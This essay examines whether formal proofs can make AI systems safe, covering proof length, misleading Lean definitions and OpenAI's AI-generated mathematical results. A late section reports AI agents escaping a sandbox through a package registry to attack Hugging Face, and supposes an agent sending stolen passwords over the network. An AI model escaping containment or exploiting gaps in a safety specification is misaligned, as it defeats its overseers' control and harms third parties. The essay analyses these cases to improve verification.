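In 2024 Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, worried that proposals to make AI safe through proofs may fail for purely quantitative reasons. A proposal can be sound in principle and still require more work than anyone can do. The results on proof length show one way this could happen, but an ordinary shortage of time and labour would be enough to make a proposal fail.

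The best-known proposals of this kind are called Guaranteed Safe AI. They combine a formal model of the world, a safety specification and a proof that the AI system meets the specification. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists several related objections, including that the guarantees won't be good enough and that AI won't help enough, or soon enough. It attributes some of the criticism to misunderstandings and some to real disagreement and uncertainty about the facts.

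Steve Omohundro, who supports such proposals, argues that by Gödel's completeness theorem there is a formal proof of any safety property that a system has. This claim is too strong, because the theorem guarantees a proof only if the property follows from the axioms, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that some true Π1 sentences don't. A safety property that covers only a fixed number of steps of a finite system does have a proof, since one can check every case. But that proof might be far too long to write down, which is Irving's worry.

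In 2024 there was good evidence that verification gets harder as programs grow. The proofs for the seL4 kernel are about 19 times as long as its code. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large projects which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. At that rate, a statement ten times as long would need a proof a hundred times as long. Proofs that rely on automatic solvers can also fail after a change as small as renaming a variable. Engineers at Amazon Web Services report that these failures increased as their code grew and eventually delayed releases.

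Since then, AI has made proofs much easier to write. Donaldson, who had turned from formal methods to testing because proofs were so hard to scale, describes the best models of late 2025 as a "step change". With their help, he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is famously long. Fountoulakis and colleagues report that the Lean proof is about 43.1 million lines long, and that AI agents working under human direction and building on existing formal proofs completed it in 24 days. That is an average of about 1.8 million lines a day, compared with around 200,000 lines in the whole seL4 development.

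These figures weaken the objection insofar as it rested on the labour of writing proofs. They don't weaken it where the shortest proof is too long for any computer, or where a good specification is hard to write. Mathematicians had agreed on what the classification theorem says long before anyone formalised it, whereas nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an advanced AI system to be safe. Donaldson's new project, Keystone, has the more modest aim of verifying the software that runs language models. A proof about that software could show that it computes a model's output correctly, but not that the output is safe to act on.

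## New concepts in the theorem statement

Suppose an AI system adds a definition of "perfect" to PA and proves "no odd number greater than 1 is perfect". The argument for accepting proofs from a conservative extension covers only conclusions in the checker's own language, so it doesn't apply to this sentence as it stands. We can replace "perfect" with its definition and get a theorem of PA, but conservativity doesn't guarantee that this is the theorem we wanted.

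### Three wrong definitions of a perfect number

A number is perfect if its divisors other than itself add up to it, as in 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 and 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14. Whether an odd number can be perfect is one of the oldest questions in mathematics. Suppose the AI system defines the word like this:

n is perfect if and only if all the divisors of n add up to n.

This has Suppes's standard form for a predicate, so it passes both of his tests. The proof takes two steps:

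- If n is greater than 1, then 1 and n are different divisors of n, so the divisors add up to at least n + 1.
- Therefore n is not perfect. In particular, no odd number greater than 1 is perfect.

The kernel accepts the proof, and the list of axioms contains nothing suspicious. But the theorem is trivially true, because under this definition no number greater than 1, odd or even, is perfect.

A second wrong definition calls n perfect if some of its smaller divisors add up to n. Whether there are infinitely many perfect numbers is another old question, and this definition makes it easy to prove that there are. Every positive multiple of 6 qualifies, since n = n/2 + n/3 + n/6. The theorem is true and not empty, but it is about a much weaker property than its wording suggests.

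Under a third definition, n is perfect if it is even and its smaller divisors add up to n, which makes "No odd number is perfect" true by definition. This mistake is the hardest to find by trying examples, because the definition is correct for every even number and can be wrong only for an odd perfect number.

Careful people make subtler mistakes of the same kind. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites one from Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture is that no packing of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space (about 74%). The project's mathematics was meant to show that there is a constant c such that, for every packing, the density inside a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r. Nicolas Scharf noticed in 2017 that the argument allowed a different c for each packing. The only difference between the two versions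 is the order of "there is a constant" and "for every packing". The weaker version is enough for the conjecture, because c/r vanishes as r grows, but it gives no bound that holds for all packings in a ball of a particular size.

### What unfolding leaves for the reader

Replacing "perfect" with its definition gives a sentence of PA, but not one that a person can easily read. PA has no symbol for a sum over divisors, so we have to describe a list of running totals. For the first wrong definition, n is perfect if there is a list a₀, a₁, …, aₙ such that:

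- a₀ = 0 and aₙ = n.
- For every k < n, the entry aₖ₊₁ is aₖ + (k + 1) if k + 1 divides n, and otherwise it equals aₖ.

PA has no lists either. The usual solution is to encode the list as two numbers c and d, so that aᵢ is the remainder when we divide c by 1 + (i + 1) · d. We then have to unfold "remainder" and "divides" as well.

The mistake remains after all this. The correct definition leaves out the last divisor, so it requires aₙ₋₁ = n instead of aₙ = n. Someone who overlooked the word "all" in the original definition is unlikely to notice a wrong index in a formula about remainders.

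Readers are better off not expanding the definitions inside the theorem statement. They should read the statement as written, then every definition it mentions, every definition those mention, and so on until they reach concepts they already trust. They also need to check the hypotheses, the order of the quantifiers and any special notation. They can skip the proof and any lemmas and definitions used only there.

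### Ten results with Lean proofs

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August 2026, announces results on ten open problems. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof for each. OpenAI takes responsibility for their correctness. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean proofs contain no placeholders for missing steps and took this to mean that every step is verified. Even if every step is verified, the formal statements may not match the ones in the manuscripts.

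OpenAI made this easier to check by putting the statements in twelve separate files. Kallel and El Louadi found that the proofs are 379 times as large as the statements (20.6 megabytes against 55.6 kilobytes). However, the statement files also contain 218 definitions of their own. The file on multicolour Ramsey numbers has 3, and the one on spherical codes has 60. The file on the closest vector problem defines its own Turing machines and its own version of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist. Some of the 218 were probably unavoidable, though, because Mathlib lacks many specialised concepts.

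The repository lists the whole development as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that an AI agent did the recorded review. Someone at OpenAI may still have read the statements.

OpenAI's Lean definition of "property (T)" shows what a reader has to know to check a theorem statement. Connes's rigidity conjecture states that certain groups are determined by an algebra of operators built from them, and OpenAI claims to have found infinitely many counterexamples. The groups must have property (T), which concerns all the ways a group can act on Hilbert spaces, which generalise ordinary space to any number of dimensions. OpenAI's definition considers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group, so it might admit groups that lack the real property. Kallel and El Louadi leave open whether this matters.

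It seems harmless for countable groups. If such a group lacks property (T) because of its action on some enormous space, countably many vectors are enough to show this, and the subspace they generate under the action is small enough to have a copy in the group's universe. This is a standard kind of argument, but only someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean is likely to think of it.

The same result caused a public dispute. Within a day of the announcement, a critic claimed that OpenAI's groups fail another condition of the conjecture, that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. The formal statement includes this condition and defines it in the usual way. Kallel and El Louadi nevertheless argue that reading the statement can't settle the matter, because the critic doubts that the lemmas about conjugates apply to the groups in question. That seems mistaken.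 If a lemma didn't apply, a sound kernel would have rejected the proof. The doubt could affect the manuscript's argument, but it could affect the formal theorem only through a fault in the checker. (That possibility isn't purely theoretical, because the repository specified Lean 4.32.0, which predates the soundness fixes of July.)

In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 reports covering all ten results and found no confirmed serious error in any main result. The reports vary in depth, and three results have only one report each. One reviewer asked for major revisions to the proof of Ehrhart's conjecture, which is about the volume of certain convex bodies, because some steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki organised the project and wrote some of the material with help from AI, so the audit isn't independent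 of the reports.

The audit distinguishes the formal statement, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement that OpenAI advertises. The reports mostly concern the manuscripts. Some compare the formal statements with the manuscripts' theorems, but the audit doesn't give the outcome for each result. This is a pity, because this comparison would often be the quickest way to remove a doubt. For example, if the formal statement of Ehrhart's conjecture is faithful and the kernel is sound, the result is true even if the manuscript's proof has gaps.

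Later work provides another kind of evidence. Zhou, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, constructed a pair of groups that also refutes Connes's conjecture. The conjecture is therefore probably false even if OpenAI's definitions contain an error, but a single pair doesn't confirm OpenAI's claim about infinitely many groups. Song proved a stronger result about the closest vector problem, but it implies OpenAI's result only if both define the problem equivalently, which someone still has to check.

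### The 722 manuscripts of October

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the repository's figure that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that the company had published about half of the results without full verification.

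The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that these revisions corrected claims and clarified hypotheses as well as repairing proofs. So some of the problems were in the statements, which a correct proof would not have fixed. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

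A Lean proof would be especially useful for the worst-written manuscripts. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. With a Lean proof, he could ignore the paper and read only the formal statement. But Kang and Kim note that OpenAI's catalogue of these formal proofs lists its own review status as "unchecked".

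*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys the constructions that the model introduced in 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems are famous. Many of these constructions occur only in the proofs, so readers of the theorems can ignore them. For example, one manuscript claims that every colouring of the plane with five colours gives some two points at distance 1 the same colour. Its proof introduces a way to turn any colouring without such a pair into a better-behaved one, to which one can apply probability theory.

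The survey initially classed 19 of the 38 main results as having Lean proofs. It judged the formal statement faithful in 17 cases, checked only part of the claim in another, and did not inspect the last. In one of the 17, the Lean files use obfuscated names, so readers can't guess what a definition is for. These readings are the most direct evidence on fidelity for the October release, and they are encouraging but limited. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, did the initial readings, and OpenAI's GPT-6 helped review them. The survey didn't run Lean on any of the proofs.

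Xie did find titles that promise more than the theorems deliver:

- "Beyond the Square-Root Exponent" is about the size of certain logic circuits with n inputs. It claims that the size must exceed 2 to the power of any fixed multiple of √n, for large enough n. A reader might expect a larger power of n in the exponent, such as n^0.51, but the improvement is far smaller.
- "Universal computation" in Navier–Stokes flows is about a fluid that an outside force pushes so that its motion simulates a computer. The construction first chooses the motion and then defines the force as whatever makes the equations true. The equations therefore hold automatically, and the real work is to show that the force is reasonable, for instance that it eventually stops changing.
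- A "counterexample" to the Baum–Connes conjecture, which relates groups to operator algebras, concerns only one part of one version of the conjecture.

Faithful formal statements would not have prevented these misunderstandings, because a title is not part of what the kernel checks.

### When an accepted safety proof implies safety

Kang and Kim ask what else must be true before someone can rely on a proof that no run of a program causes a violation. They give four conditions:

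1. The verifier is sound, so it accepts only valid proofs in its theory.
2. The theory is consistent. This is enough because the claim is Π1.
3. The mathematical definitions are adequate, so a "violation" in the formal sense covers everything that people mean by one.
4. The "schema" is adequate. The schema connects the mathematical model to the deployed system, for instance by specifying which real channels count as inputs.

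If all four hold, the deployed system is safe. It may be safe even if some of them fail, but then the proof is no longer a good reason to believe it. The first two are precise mathematical claims, while the third and fourth depend on what people mean and how the system works.

Kang and Kim illustrate the fourth condition with an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents in an isolated environment whose only connection to the internet was a package registry, a service for downloading software. The agents escaped through the registry and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment on the assumption that the registry only fetched packages, but the agents could also use it to send requests to other servers. Even a valid proof based on that assumption would not have prevented the escape.

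The third condition can fail even if the model of the system is accurate. Suppose the specification defines an escape as writing a file outside the sandbox. An agent that sends stolen passwords over the network hasn't escaped under this definition, so a correct proof of safety doesn't rule out sending passwords this way.

Conservativity helps only with the second condition. If E is conservative over PA for Π1 sentences, and the safety claim is in PA's language, then we need only the consistency of PA. If the definition of a violation uses a concept that E introduces through axioms, the claim isn't in PA's language and the theorem doesn't cover it. (Kang and Kim don't discuss conservativity, so this step is an inference.)

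### Concepts that agree on every known case

Examples alone never determine a concept. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Before that date, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue. In 1982 Saul Kripke described "quus", an operation that agrees with addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only added numbers below 57, their answers fit both operations.

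An AI system also learns most of its concepts from examples, so it might use a word as we do in every case we have seen but differently in a new case. Similarly, the third definition of "perfect" agrees with ours on every even number but makes the theorem trivial.

The best reply is that a formal definition makes the prover's private concept irrelevant. If the definition of + consists of m + 0 = m and m + (n + 1) = (m + n) + 1, then PA proves 68 + 57 = 125 and refutes 68 + 57 = 5. The checker applies the rules in the file, whatever the AI system "had in mind". To use quus, the prover has to write a definition with an exception at 57, which a reader can find in the file.

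This reply shows only that the formal definition's use inside the system is fixed, not that the definition matches our concept. Even the axioms of PA don't fully determine what a "number" is, because they also have nonstandard models. But that doesn't affect what PA proves, and people who learn arithmetic from each other face the same difficulty. When a concept has an agreed mathematical definition, checking the formal definition against it is manageable. The worry is much more serious for a word such as "harm", because we have no agreed definition to check against, and a formal version that gives the right answer in every test scenario might still give the wrong one in a new scenario.

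Kallel and El Louadi use an argument by the philosopher James Fetzer to conclude that no program can check fidelity. A program can compare a formal statement with an informal question only if the question is also stated formally. Someone then has to check that this second formal statement matches the question, and so on until a person simply judges that one does.

The argument shows that the process has to end in a judgement that isn't a formal proof, but not that a person has to judge every new definition from scratch. Once people have accepted one definition of "perfect", a proof can show that another is equivalent to it. The argument also doesn't show that an AI system couldn't make the final judgement well. The AI system that wrote the proof shouldn't make it, because it could repeat its own mistake or have an incentive to hide it.

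### Ways to check a definition

The simplest way to check a definition is to test it on some cases. The prover can supply short proofs that 6 and 28 are perfect and that 12 is not. Testing both examples and non-examples matters because a definition can be too narrow or too broad. Some concepts have no cases that a program can simply compute, but the prover can still prove basic facts about them. For property (T), it could prove that every finite group has the property and that the integers under addition do not.

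A stronger check is a proof that the new definition is equivalent to a familiar one. The table shows the results for the three wrong definitions.

| Check | All divisors | Some smaller divisors | Even, and smaller divisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 is perfect | fails | passes | passes |
| 12 is not perfect | passes | fails | passes |
| Equivalent to the usual definition | false | false | true only if no odd number is perfect |

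The last entry shows why proofs of equivalence are useful. No test on even numbers exposes the third definition, but the prover can't show that it is equivalent to the usual one without answering the original question. Once the prover has supplied such a proof and the checker has verified it, readers can ignore the new definition, because they can restate the theorem with the familiar one.

Sometimes a new definition only needs to imply the familiar one, or be implied by it. If the theorem states that everything with property P has property Q, it is enough that the familiar P implies the new P and the new Q implies the familiar Q. In a safety proof, for example, the new definition of a violation must include everything that people consider a violation. If it also includes some harmless actions, the proof is harder to find but still rules out everything that people consider a violation.

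If no familiar formal definition exists, a second person or AI system can formalise the informal statement without seeing the first version, and the prover can then try to prove the two equivalent. A failed attempt shows where to look for a mistake. A successful proof is weaker evidence, because both versions may contain the same misunderstanding, especially if the same AI model wrote them or both writers worked from a faulty source. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a review that wrongly objected that a condition in OpenAI's quantum result was reversed. Software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. Two formalisers working from that text would have made the same mistake.

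The last option is to remove the new concept from the statement by proving a consequence that uses only older concepts. This takes the least reading, but it works only if there is a consequence worth proving. The theorem about colouring the plane needs only points, distances and colours, so its statement is easy to check however strange the proof is. OpenAI's result on Connes's conjecture needs 22 definitions, and there is no obvious way to state it without concepts like property (T). For software, the statement might list the files a program may change and the network addresses it may contact. An engineer can review such a list without understanding the proof, but the list has to include every channel the deployed system has.
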